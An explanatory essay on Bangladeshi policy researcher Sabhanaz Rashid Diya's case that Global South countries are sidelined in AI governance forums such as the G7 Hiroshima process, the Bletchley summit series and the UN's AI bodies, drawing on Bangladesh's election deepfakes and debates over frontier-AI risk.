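# Sabhanaz Rashid Diya on the exclusion of the Global South from international AI governance forums

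## Who Diya is and which forums are in dispute

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya is a Bangladeshi technology policy researcher and the founder of the Tech Global Institute, a nonprofit concerned with how poorer countries fare when others design and regulate digital technology. She previously headed Meta's public policy for Bangladesh. She argues that the main international forums on artificial intelligence (AI) sideline the countries where most people live.

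The first of those forums date from 2023, when the G7 group of rich democracies started the Hiroshima AI Process, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the UN Secretary-General appointed an expert advisory body. The UN General Assembly added a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue in August 2025. The five produce declarations, codes of conduct, reports and discussions but make no law, so the importance of who takes part depends a good deal on how much those outputs matter.

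### Diya and her institute

Diya founded her first organisation, the One Degree Initiative Foundation, in 2006, before she moved to the United States. It mentored people aged 16 to 25 who wanted to use technology to improve public services, according to Prothom Alo's *Facebook*, a 2020 news item on her appointment at Facebook. She holds a master's degree in public policy from the University of California, Berkeley. *Sabhanz Rashid Diya*, a speaker's profile from the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum (APrIGF), records that she has also worked for the World Bank, the US aid agency USAID and the Gates Foundation, where she led policy and advocacy work on the digital economy, data and AI.

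Facebook introduced Diya to Bangladesh's telecommunications minister, Mustafa Jabbar, on 7 September 2020, in a video call from its regional headquarters in Singapore. News outlets described her job differently. A bdnews24 story, *Facebook appoints Bangla-speaking Bangladeshi content supervisor* (2020), said she would administer Bangladeshi content and resolve problems with it. Prothom Alo called her the country manager, and The Daily Star's *Facebook appoints Sabhanaz Rashid as public policy manager of Bangladesh* gave the title that best fits her later work. According to her Oxford Internet Institute profile, she became head of public policy for Bangladesh and led teams responsible for government relations, content governance, privacy and transparency. People in such posts deal with ministers and regulators on the company's behalf and advise the company on how its rules will work in the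 country.

That day, Jabbar said he was pleased to have a Bangla speaker to deal with, because his ministry could now reach her easily and expect quick answers.

In *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms in the Global South*, Diya (2024) compared platforms' written rules with the material that voters were seeing. American platforms were then writing policies on deepfakes, which are audio and video made or altered with AI, and Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only these. But most of the doctored material in the Global South was "cheapfakes", which people make with basic editing tools by cropping a photo, stitching clips together or putting an old video in a false setting. In Bangladesh's January 2024 election, she wrote, cheapfakes figured in nearly half of the false and misleading information, and deepfakes in less than 2 percent. She wanted platforms to judge manipulated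 media by the harm it does, regardless of the tool used, and to consider the particular risks in these countries when they write policy. She does not mention her own time at Meta in the column, so it is evidence of her opinion of the rules, not an insider's account of how Meta arrived at them.

She makes a similar complaint about Bangladeshi law. The Daily Star's *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya* lists her columns for the newspaper from 2015 to 2025, on subjects including surveillance, satellite internet and the Rohingya refugee crisis. The newspaper summarizes her January 2024 piece on the draft Personal Data Protection Act as saying that the drafters copied existing frameworks and so missed "critical local nuances".

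Shortly before that election, the Tech Global Institute released a study of how Bangladesh's two leading parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, reached millions of people and tried to sway them. The study drew on Facebook data, according to Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024), so Diya's institute was examining her former employer's platform in the country she had once handled for the company.

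The institute says it aims to close gaps in equity and accountability in how people design and govern technology. In July 2024 it joined the Global Network Initiative, through which technology companies and civil society groups work on free expression and privacy. The initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024) describes the institute's network of more than 90 experts in 26 cities and its three fields of work: platform accountability, responsible and inclusive AI, and global internet governance.

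The institute is Canadian, and Canada is in the G7. Diya called this "a really interesting place to be" in June 2025 at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. She said her staff follow the G7 and the G20 and try to work out how both fit the priorities of the communities they serve, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025). The Internet Governance Forum's *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI for All through G7 and G20* (2025), the organisers' plan for the session, lists the institute, Canada's foreign ministry (Global Affairs Canada) and the think tank Research ICT Africa as joint organisers. Diya's institute was therefore working with a G7 government on a session that aimed, among other things, to find ways of getting more voices from poorer countries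 into G7 and G20 discussions of AI.

She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Her field there appears to be global AI governance, according to the entry *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya* on The Org, a website of organisation charts.

### Global South, Global Majority and frontier AI

"Global South" is a political term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. It includes India and Bangladesh, although both lie north of the equator. "Global Majority" refers to largely the same countries and their peoples, and those who prefer it want to stress that most of humanity lives there.

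Writers use "Global South" and "Global Majority" interchangeably. The Oxford Internet Institute describes Diya's institute as working for the Global South, while the Global Network Initiative describes it as working within the Global Majority. Her column on cheapfakes uses one term in the headline and mostly the other in the text. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, uses both in a single paper on AI governance.

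The size of the grouping causes more trouble than its name. Oweke, who wrote *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. A grouping that large includes India, which signed the Bletchley declaration and has since hosted its own summit, and Brazil and South Africa, which have both chaired the G20. It also includes many states that have done none of these things. The claim that forums leave out the Global South can therefore be true of most of its members but false of the largest.

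"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When governments met at Bletchley, the most powerful model available to the public was OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer systems have long since overtaken. Frontier models still come from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. Nearly every other country, rich or poor, uses these models but doesn't build them.

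### The G7's Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. It has no members from the Global South. Its governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held the presidency, to agree on how developers of advanced AI systems should research and reduce the risks. The process produced a set of guiding principles and the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organisations Developing Advanced AI Systems.

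The code is a voluntary one for companies. To check whether they follow it, the G7 relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD runs a framework through which companies report how they follow the code, though no law requires them to report. Rachovitsa notes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that a first round of companies has reported, many of them from a group of 16 that had already made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit.

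The G7's interest has since declined. Its leaders mostly left the governance of leading AI models off the agenda when they met in Canada in June 2025, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) pointed out in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

Diya spoke about the Hiroshima process that same month, at the Internet Governance Forum, in remarks on the movement of data across borders. More and more governments want to keep data at home, often to the detriment of an open internet, and she said that no strong global agreement existed on letting it flow "with trust". She proposed that Canada use its G7 presidency to bring governments and outside groups together to write shared principles, building on the Hiroshima process. Data flow is a narrower subject than the safety of frontier models, and her remarks are not a judgment on the code of conduct.

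### Bletchley and the AI summit series

The British government, then under Rishi Sunak, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, near London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegates from 27 governments attended, along with the heads of the leading AI companies.

Its main formal output was the Bletchley Declaration. Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed it. (Rachovitsa counts 29 states, presumably including the EU.) The signatories agreed that AI poses short-term and longer-term risks, that developers of powerful systems are responsible for making them safe, and that countries should work together to identify and reduce the dangers. They did not try to agree on enforceable rules.

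Sunak also announced other measures at the summit, some of which have had more lasting practical importance than the declaration. AI companies agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests. It was never clear how much this added, since Sunak had announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access", and he did not explain how the new agreement differed. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took on a report setting out what scientists agree on about the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. The 2025 edition was written by 100 experts, with advisers representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

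Bletchley was the first of a series of government summits on AI, followed by Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi summit was the first organised by a Global Majority country, according to Brookings' *What Got Lost in the Global AI Summit Circuit* (2026). The series has no charter or fixed membership, and Rachovitsa thinks governments like it partly for that informality.

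### The United Nations bodies

The UN's work began with an advisory panel, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 to examine how countries could cooperate better in governing AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, including co-chairs Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Sony sat with academics, officials and campaigners, including Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government, and Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan. Because the body was a panel of experts rather than a meeting of states, it could make recommendations but could not commit any government to them.

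They delivered their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) recounts that the report acknowledged that governments were cooperating more on AI, but without Global South countries. The Advisory Body's recommendations included a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue. UN member states wrote both into the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology that they adopted in 2024. After further negotiations, the General Assembly created the two bodies with a single resolution in August 2025.

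The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose job is to assess how AI is changing people's lives. The UN took nominations from scientists and other experts in all regions until 31 October 2025. IISD (2025), a think tank on sustainable development, calls the panel the first global scientific body on AI. That is fair if "global" means that the UN's whole membership created it, though Bengio's group had already published an international scientific report with advisers from thirty countries.

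The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI policy with scientists, companies and civil society. The UN formally launched it on 25 September 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states may take part on an equal footing, as iAfrica's *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* explains. Unlike the G7 and Bletchley, it has no host or club that decides which countries are included. Its mandate is to deliberate, and it has no power to regulate companies or oblige states to do so.

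### What binds anyone

None of these outputs is legally binding. The Hiroshima code is voluntary, the Bletchley Declaration is a political commitment, the Advisory Body gave advice, and the two newer UN bodies exist to assess and to discuss. The European Union, however, has a binding AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Rachovitsa calls it the first treaty on AI.

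Governments can abandon a political commitment as easily as they made it. Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, some fifteen months after Bletchley. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa argues that the institute's work also narrowed, moving away from wider harms to society and towards protecting systems against attack and misuse.

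Voluntary agreements have still had effects. Within about two years of Bletchley, seven more countries, including India, had set up safety institutes modelled on Britain's. Rachovitsa also describes the OECD as the place where broad principles become practices that governments can write into national regulation. If so, a code that seven rich countries agreed on could later shape the law in countries that had no say in drafting it.

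## Her case that Global Majority countries are left out

Diya complained that Bangladesh's draft Personal Data Protection Act copied rules that the country's government had no part in writing. The Daily Star published her column on the draft, "Don't the poor have a right to privacy?", on 28 January 2024, Data Privacy Day.

The column only partly supports her wider case. If governments borrow rules from elsewhere, it matters who writes the originals. But Bangladesh's own drafters copied these rules when they were free to write something else, and taking part in talks in London or Geneva would not have changed that.

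### What Diya has said about the forums

Diya's fullest remarks on any of the forums are about the G7. She made them in June 2025, at the Internet Governance Forum session that her institute helped to organise. She spoke for the institute but mentioned, according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, that she was also a co-chair of the T7, the network of think tanks that advises the G7. She therefore had some access to the G7, though only as an adviser.

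She said trust between the Global Majority and many Western governments was falling, and more countries wanted control of their own technology. She wanted three things from Canada's G7 presidency: shared principles for moving data across borders, democratic oversight of digital public infrastructure, and investment in AI capacity. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as digital identity, on which governments and businesses build services. She thought private companies owned more and more of it and often neglected the public interest, so governments should shape the market as well as regulate it. She wanted investment in AI capacity aimed at particular regions and at sectors such as health and agriculture. Because countries are at different stages of AI development, she said the investment should be based on the needs of poorer countries, after consultations that include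 communities left behind in the past.

Diya's remarks amount to a request for a better G7 agenda. She did not ask the G7 to admit more members or accuse it of shutting anyone out. The moderator, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, came closer to that accusation when she said that Global Majority countries are often excluded from meaningful participation. In their description of the session on the Internet Governance Forum's website, the organisers made the same charge and added that the countries AI affects most have the least representation in decisions. Diya was one of the seven organisers, so she shares responsibility for the text. The organisers also included officials from the Canadian and South African governments, so the criticism came partly from within government.

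The argument is spread over several texts. According to the session's organisers, the countries that AI affects most have the least say. Diya's institute told the UN in 2026 that the Global North's rules and priorities dominate the debate. Diya's own columns describe how the resulting policies can fit other countries badly. Her examples are a privacy bill that overlooks Bangladesh and social media companies' policies on AI fakery that miss the cruder fakes common in the Global South. None of these texts discusses the Bletchley summit, and the criticisms of it below come from other people.

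Diya's remedy relies heavily on people outside government. At the end of the session, she said that nonprofits and think tanks can work across rival groupings. Her own organisation had taken part in the G20 since India's presidency, in early talks in the BRICS group of emerging economies, and now in the G7. In a proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, she and her co-organisers also asked how to consult indigenous and marginalised communities about the design and use of AI.

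Giving seats only to governments would not achieve this, and her writing on Bangladesh suggests why. In October 2024 she wrote in The Daily Star that state agencies had spied extensively on ordinary citizens in the decade before that summer's uprising, and that people had censored themselves online and moved to encrypted messaging. If Britain had given Bangladesh a seat at Bletchley in 2023, the government responsible for those agencies would have filled it.

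### The institute's submission to the UN

Before the UN Global Dialogue first met in July 2026, the Tech Global Institute sent it recommendations. The institute argued that the Global North's regulations and priorities still dominate AI governance debates, according to *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, a news item from CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy. The institute wants others to stop treating policies written by countries in Latin America, Africa or Asia as secondary adaptations of European or American models.

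The institute identified gaps in four areas:

- the extraction of data;
- the working conditions of gig workers and of the people who prepare data for AI;
- surveillance that uses AI;
- "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text to train on, which the dominant AI systems leave out.

It added that many Global Majority countries use imported AI systems without local auditors or any meaningful oversight.

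Three of its recommendations concern the systems themselves. It recommended regional AI audit units, which could presumably serve countries too small to keep their own specialists. It also recommended support for multilingual benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do in different languages. The third recommendation was to require developers to disclose how they tested a system and where it falls short, with failure rates broken down by language and gender.

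The breakdown matters because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a company tests a system on 95 English questions for every 5 in Bangla, and the system fails on 2 percent of the English questions and 20 percent of the Bangla ones. The overall failure rate is 2.9 percent, which looks fine to a buyer in Dhaka, even though the system will fail on about 20 percent of the questions its users ask in Bangla.

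The Dialogue cannot make any company disclose this. Governments would have to pass their own laws. If a small country acted alone, a large developer might leave its market rather than comply, but a regional requirement would be harder to ignore.

The institute's other four recommendations concern how the Dialogue is run: regional consultations, help with interpretation, funding for grassroots groups to take part, and a way to track whether governments keep their commitments. None of these is a request for seats, because every UN member already has one.

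Shortly before the Geneva meeting, three staff members of the nonprofit AI Safety Asia made a similar argument in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026). They wanted people to judge the Dialogue by its follow-through as well as participation. They proposed a regular reporting cycle, a formal route for outside evidence to reach the delegates, and a short list of workstreams, each with named leaders from different regions. Their model was the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records in turn. Their proposal is more specific than the institute's request for an accountability mechanism, and it would put pressure on governments to explain their follow-through at the next meeting.

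### Who takes part

The G7 is the simplest case, as none of its members belongs to the Global South.

Representation at Bletchley was more mixed. Of the 28 countries that signed the declaration, three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile). India, Indonesia and the Philippines also signed, bringing the count to eight, or nine with China. Bangladesh and the Caribbean and Pacific island states did not sign. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* notes that the signatories came from every continent, but three of 54 countries is thin representation for Africa.

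Later summits drew more signatures. Sixty-one countries signed the Paris declaration and 88 signed in New Delhi, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). About 100 UN members still did not sign the New Delhi text.

The UN Advisory Body's members were experts, so the fairest way to count them is by where they worked. Of the 39 members on the UN's list, nine worked in Global South countries other than China: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago. Two more worked in China. Nine also came from American companies, foundations and research institutions. This method misses some people with roots in the Global South, such as Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador who sat as the UN's technology envoy. Still, the share is low for countries where most people live, especially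 since the body's organisers could choose anyone they liked.

The most quoted figure, from the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, is that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of the seven non-UN AI initiatives it examined, which included the G7's and Bletchley's. Only seven countries were party to all of them. Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation said in Devex's *Mind the AI gap* in 2026 that forums such as the G7 and G20 leave out over 100 countries.

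The figure of 118 is strong evidence, but it dates from 2024. It implies that 75 UN members had joined at least one of the seven initiatives by then. Since 88 countries signed in New Delhi, at least ten or so of the 118 must have signed an international AI text since 2024.

### Attendance, agenda and decision

India, Kenya, Nigeria and others signed the Bletchley Declaration, and every state has a seat at the UN. How well this answers the charge of exclusion depends on whether "left out" refers to attending a meeting, setting its agenda or making its decisions.

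Diya's claim that Global Majority countries are left out is too broad if it refers to attendance. It is right about the G7 and about most small and poor countries at Bletchley, but wrong about India and Brazil. Hosts may have reasons to keep a meeting small, though Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, thinks developed countries underrate the case for inviting more countries.

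The UN no longer has a formal barrier to participation, but many countries still seem to have been absent from its Geneva meeting. Richardson, a delegate, estimates in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2* that about 100 countries were present. If she is right, nearly half the UN's members were absent. She does not say which ones, and some may have been rich countries with little interest in the UN. The Nepali columnist Sigdel (2026), in *Can the Majority World keep up in the AI race?*, considered the meeting's themes highly relevant to the least developed countries, including the aim of closing the AI divides between countries. But he thought developing nations' voices were still missing from global AI talks after the meeting.

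The charge is strongest on agenda-setting, at least for the forums that rich countries run. The British government chose the Bletchley summit's subject and guests. China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke there and called for more "representation and voice of developing countries", ITPro reports. China has its own reasons to present itself as their champion, so his speech is weak evidence of what those countries wanted. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, makes the complaint on their behalf in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). It argues that the many AI events of recent years have produced a system that marginalises many developing countries' priorities, and it credits the New Delhi summit with showing that a host can put those priorities first.

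Diya's fellow organisers grouped the G20 with the G7, but India, Brazil and South Africa chaired the G20 in turn from 2023 to 2025, and each changed what its members discussed. India introduced digital public infrastructure. Brazil then added the integrity of online information, which the G20 had never taken up, and won ministers' agreement on it, as one of its diplomats recalled in the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of the 2025 session. Brazil also proposed an AI task force. South Africa kept the task force going but left information integrity off its formal agenda. A country that holds the chair can evidently set the agenda, though the next chair may drop the subject. The complaint about exclusion applies fully to the G7, which no Global South country can chair.

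The G7's members alone settled the text of the Hiroshima code. There was much less to decide at Bletchley and the UN. Research ICT Africa points out that the Dialogue can influence other bodies' agendas and help states agree on non-binding norms, and that its sessions might lead to UN resolutions. But as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes, the advanced chips, computing power and AI capabilities are mostly in the United States and China. An equal seat at the Dialogue gives Nepal no say, and France very little, over a model that a company in California is about to release.

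Many people pressing for inclusion therefore ask for more than attendance. In its submission to the Dialogue, PNAI (2026), the Internet Governance Forum's policy network on AI, wanted people from the Global South to shape priorities, contribute to decisions and have the money and training to carry them out. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* calls for the same for academics and civil society groups, especially those from the Global Majority. Bąk and colleagues propose a practical check in which reviewers would read the Dialogue's outputs to see whether the knowledge of the groups it consulted had shaped the conclusions.

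### Whether the Global South is one bloc

It is fair to object that all these counts treat the Global South as a single group. Okolo and Raji (2026) define the Global Majority partly by a shared experience of social and economic marginalisation, but that experience doesn't give its members the same interests in AI. Chatham House instead divides countries into AI superpowers, middle powers and developing countries, and the Global South has members in all three if it includes China. India can host a summit and chair the G20, while Nepal can do neither and has no particular reason to think that India speaks for it.

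People who agree that Global Majority countries are left out still disagree about policy. At the 2025 session, Diya wanted a framework, grounded in human rights law, that would let data flow across borders. Gillwald, who spoke next, doubted that free flow could be fair under present conditions. By her figures, 70 percent of the traffic went out of Africa and only 30 percent came in. She wanted mechanisms to correct the imbalance, and pointed to African policies that put more weight on redistribution. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Diya also wanted safeguards, but it would be hard to draft a single provision that represented both positions.

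Bąk and colleagues also demand a permanent UN workstream on catastrophic risks from AI, which is not among the institute's recommendations.

The objection weakens any claim that the Global South has one agenda which the forums ignore. It does less harm to the complaint about who takes part, and partly supports it, because if India and Brazil cannot speak for Nepal or Bangladesh, their signatures at Bletchley do little to make up for the absence of other countries. It also strengthens the institute's case for regional consultations, where governments and civil society groups could debate such differences before taking them to Geneva.

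## Whether the forums put the wrong risks first

The British government focused the Bletchley summit on two dangers of frontier AI. One was misuse, for example by a terrorist who uses a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Diya's evidence is mostly about harms that people identify by looking at how AI affects a particular country, given its languages, politics and institutions. She criticizes technology companies' priorities, not the summit's, but the Bangladeshi cases she describes are a fair way to check what the summit left out.

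British officials deliberately left such harms out of the summit. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for the public, they accepted that misinformation, bias and mass automation were risks. But they thought existing international processes and national policies could best address them, and pointed to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process. The summit had only two days and about 100 participants, so they had to limit its scope.

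This division of labour made sense for Britain but was much less useful to Bangladesh, which belonged to none of those four groups. Bangladesh was left with its own policies, and its government's supporters were among the people spreading the fakes.

One of the eight roundtables on the first day at Bletchley covered election disruption and global inequality, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Its participants concluded that frontier AI threatened democracy and human rights, and they wanted tests that take account of where people use a system. But *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes its signatories as "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and treats disinformation mainly as an existing problem that frontier AI might make worse.

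### The deepfakes of 2023

In September 2023 BD Politico, an online news outlet, posted a video on X in which a newsreader for "World News" accused US diplomats of interfering in Bangladesh's upcoming election. The newsreader was "Edward", an avatar from HeyGen, a Los Angeles company whose customers could make such clips for as little as $24 a month. Parkin's *Deepfakes for $24 a month*, published in the Financial Times in December 2023, described this and other fakes that pro-government outlets and influencers had promoted.

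Several fakes targeted the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). A Facebook video appeared to show its exiled leader, Tarique Rahman, suggesting that the party keep quiet about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States, a damaging position in a mostly Muslim country. Diya's institute and Witness, a nonprofit that helps people use technology to defend human rights, judged the video likely to be AI-made. Another video, made with software from the Israeli company D-ID, showed the leader of the party's youth wing lying about his age. Sexually explicit AI videos of several women leaders also circulated widely, according to Global Voices' *Meta accuses ruling party and think tank of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2024).

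The companies were slow to act. Meta removed the Rahman video after the Financial Times asked about it, and a BNP official said Meta mostly ignored the party's own requests. D-ID said it was taking steps to block the user. X and HeyGen did not reply to the newspaper.

Google and Meta had recently announced that campaigns must disclose digitally altered political adverts. Diya told Parkin that this would do little in Bangladesh, where adverts are a smaller part of political communication, and she called the companies' solutions "very western-centric". The newsreader and Rahman clips appear to have been ordinary posts, so a rule about adverts would not have covered them.

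None of this required frontier AI. The Edward avatar would still have been available for $24 a month even if the governments at Bletchley had solved every problem on their list.

Although the 2024 election is good evidence that cheap AI tools had reached Bangladeshi politics and that the companies were not ready, it does little to show that AI was already a major cause of deception there. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the Bangladeshi research firm Digitally Right, said at the time that AI disinformation was "still at an experimentation level" and that people made most fakes with ordinary editing software. That fits Diya's later figure of less than 2 percent for deepfakes.

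### Detection and denial

Diya thought that AI fakes were a lesser danger than politicians dismissing genuine footage as AI-made, a tactic that researchers call the liar's dividend. Her warning was about the Global South in general, and the example in the Financial Times story came from India, where a politician claimed that a leaked recording, in which he allegedly discussed corruption in his party, was fake. Fact-checkers rejected his claim.

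Fact-checkers need reliable tools to do this, and the tools work worst outside the West. In WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), Sam Gregory of Witness said that most detectors offered 85 to 90 percent confidence, and far less when the people in a clip were not white or not speaking English. Developers had trained them mainly on Western faces and American-accented English, and on high-quality recordings. Many people in Africa film on cheap phones, and compression by a social media site can also fool a detector. In March 2026, the Stimson Center held *Truth or Tech*, an event on AI audio, and its organisers still described the available tools as trained on too few languages.

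Even 90 percent accuracy is poor when AI fakes are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 misleading clips are AI-made, which is roughly Diya's figure for 2024. A tool that is right nine times in ten would correctly flag 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Anyone who relied on it would report 116 deepfakes, almost six times the true number. Diya told WIRED that inflated numbers like these could lead legislators to crack down on imaginary problems. A tool that wrongly flags genuine footage would also help a politician deny that the footage is real.

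Researchers can send a clip to a better-equipped laboratory abroad, but Diya said that a confident answer takes at least a few weeks, and by then the damage is done. She would rather see money go to news outlets and civil society groups that people trust, but she thought funders were putting more into detection. In her column on cheapfakes, she also wrote that the platforms' disclaimers are mostly in English, and that labels and watermarks could expose a dissident who made the material.

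### What the 2026 counts show

Bangladesh voted again on 12 February 2026, after the uprising that removed Sheikh Hasina's government. In *2026 election misinformation trends*, Raso used reports from nine fact-checking organisations to count false political claims between 11 December and 20 February. Raso works for Dismislab, the fact-checking arm of Chowdhury's firm. The nine organisations debunked 1,185 claims, of which 528 were directly about the election. AI had generated or altered about 12 percent of these election claims, or roughly 63.

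Other counts differ because they cover different material:

| Source | What it counted | AI-made items |
|---|---|---|
| Raso | False claims about the election | About 63 of 528 |
| Raso | All false political claims | 150 of 1,185 |
| Global Voices | Fact-checked AI fakes about parties, politicians and the election | 72 |
| The Daily Star | AI-made content on Facebook before the vote | Nearly 97 |

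The last two figures come from Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) and *The social media battlefield* (2026), which reported the newspaper's count.

AI's share seems to have grown since 2024, from under 2 percent to about 12 percent. The size of the increase is uncertain, because Diya counted deepfakes and Raso counted anything that AI had generated or altered. Diya's point about crude fakes still holds, since more than half of the cases in Raso's analysis were graphic cards that imitated news outlets. In the last 48 hours before polling, fact-checkers found 95 false claims about the election, of which at most 11 were made with AI.

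Even so, some AI fakes were potent. After a gunman shot the activist Osman Hadi in December, people shared a picture of a student leader having tea with the alleged attacker, which fact-checkers found was AI-generated. A clip of an invented fruit seller criticising the BNP passed 8 million views, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*.

By then the authorities had set up a unit to monitor social media and were working with Meta, an election spokesman told AFP in a story that Malay Mail (2026) carried. Results were patchy, and Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* describes a video still online four days after the army publicly warned about such content. Global Voices counted 47 cases against the BNP and 13 against the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, although a Jamaat official complained in the Prothom Alo article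 that his party was the main target.

The BNP then won by a landslide, but it might have won by more without the fakes, and opponents may have attacked it most because it was already ahead. The 8 million views don't show how many voters were persuaded, because some people watched more than once, some could not vote in Bangladesh, and some already disliked the BNP. The counts cover only what fact-checkers found and chose to debunk. To learn whether AI changed votes, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the material, which these counts don't do.

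### The case for frontier risk

The best argument against putting local harms first comes partly from African researchers. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) for CIGI, the think tank where Diya is a senior fellow. They defined "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level, and expected such systems within five to ten years.

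They foresee six dangers. Companies in rich countries could automate the work they now send abroad, taking away poorer countries' main advantage, cheap labour. Armed groups could get autonomous weapons from foreign backers or smugglers, as some already get drones. Governments could watch and silence their critics at little cost. AI systems could manipulate people who trust technology and have had less schooling. Western values built into models could push other cultures aside. A system with the wrong goals could kill very large numbers of people.

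Abungu and colleagues argue that countries in the Global South should form coalitions and press companies and Western governments while AI systems are still in development, because they could do little later. If Kenya banned a dangerous model that ran on servers in another country, Kenyans could still reach it through a virtual private network, and the government would have no power over the data centre. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society.

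The argument is strong on timing but weaker on leverage, because the paper doesn't explain why a company in California would listen to such a coalition. The claim about manipulation is also partly a guess based on studies of who believes misinformation. But the six dangers don't simply repeat Bletchley's list, since surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs are larger versions of locally grounded harms. A government that ignored those harms today would be poorly prepared for the versions that Abungu and colleagues fear.

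The evidence on Bletchley's two risks has changed since 2023. Participants in its roundtable on loss of control thought the models of the time were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal. That assessment is out of date, as models now work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This removes one reason for thinking loss of control is a remote problem, though it doesn't prove that it will happen.

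On biological weapons, the roundtable on misuse judged that models of GPT-4's generation made attacks slightly easier for unsophisticated people. Anthropic made a more serious judgment in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), treating that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, which concerns non-novel chemical or biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) is more reassuring. In their randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

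These findings are compatible. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Opus 5.5. A trained biologist might gain more, and a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. Anthropic's threshold is a company's judgment about when to take precautions, and a model can reach it without anyone having built a weapon. The risk is uncertain, but Bangladesh has a stake in it whether or not Bangladeshis use the model. An epidemic started with AI's help could reach Dhaka, and Bangladesh would suffer more than Britain because it has few hospital beds.

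In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make an economic case for safety and security. They think people adopt technology they trust, and cite the Kenyan mobile payment service M-PESA, which people adopted partly because it was secure and had solid institutional backing. They also cite a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4 percent of a year's GDP.

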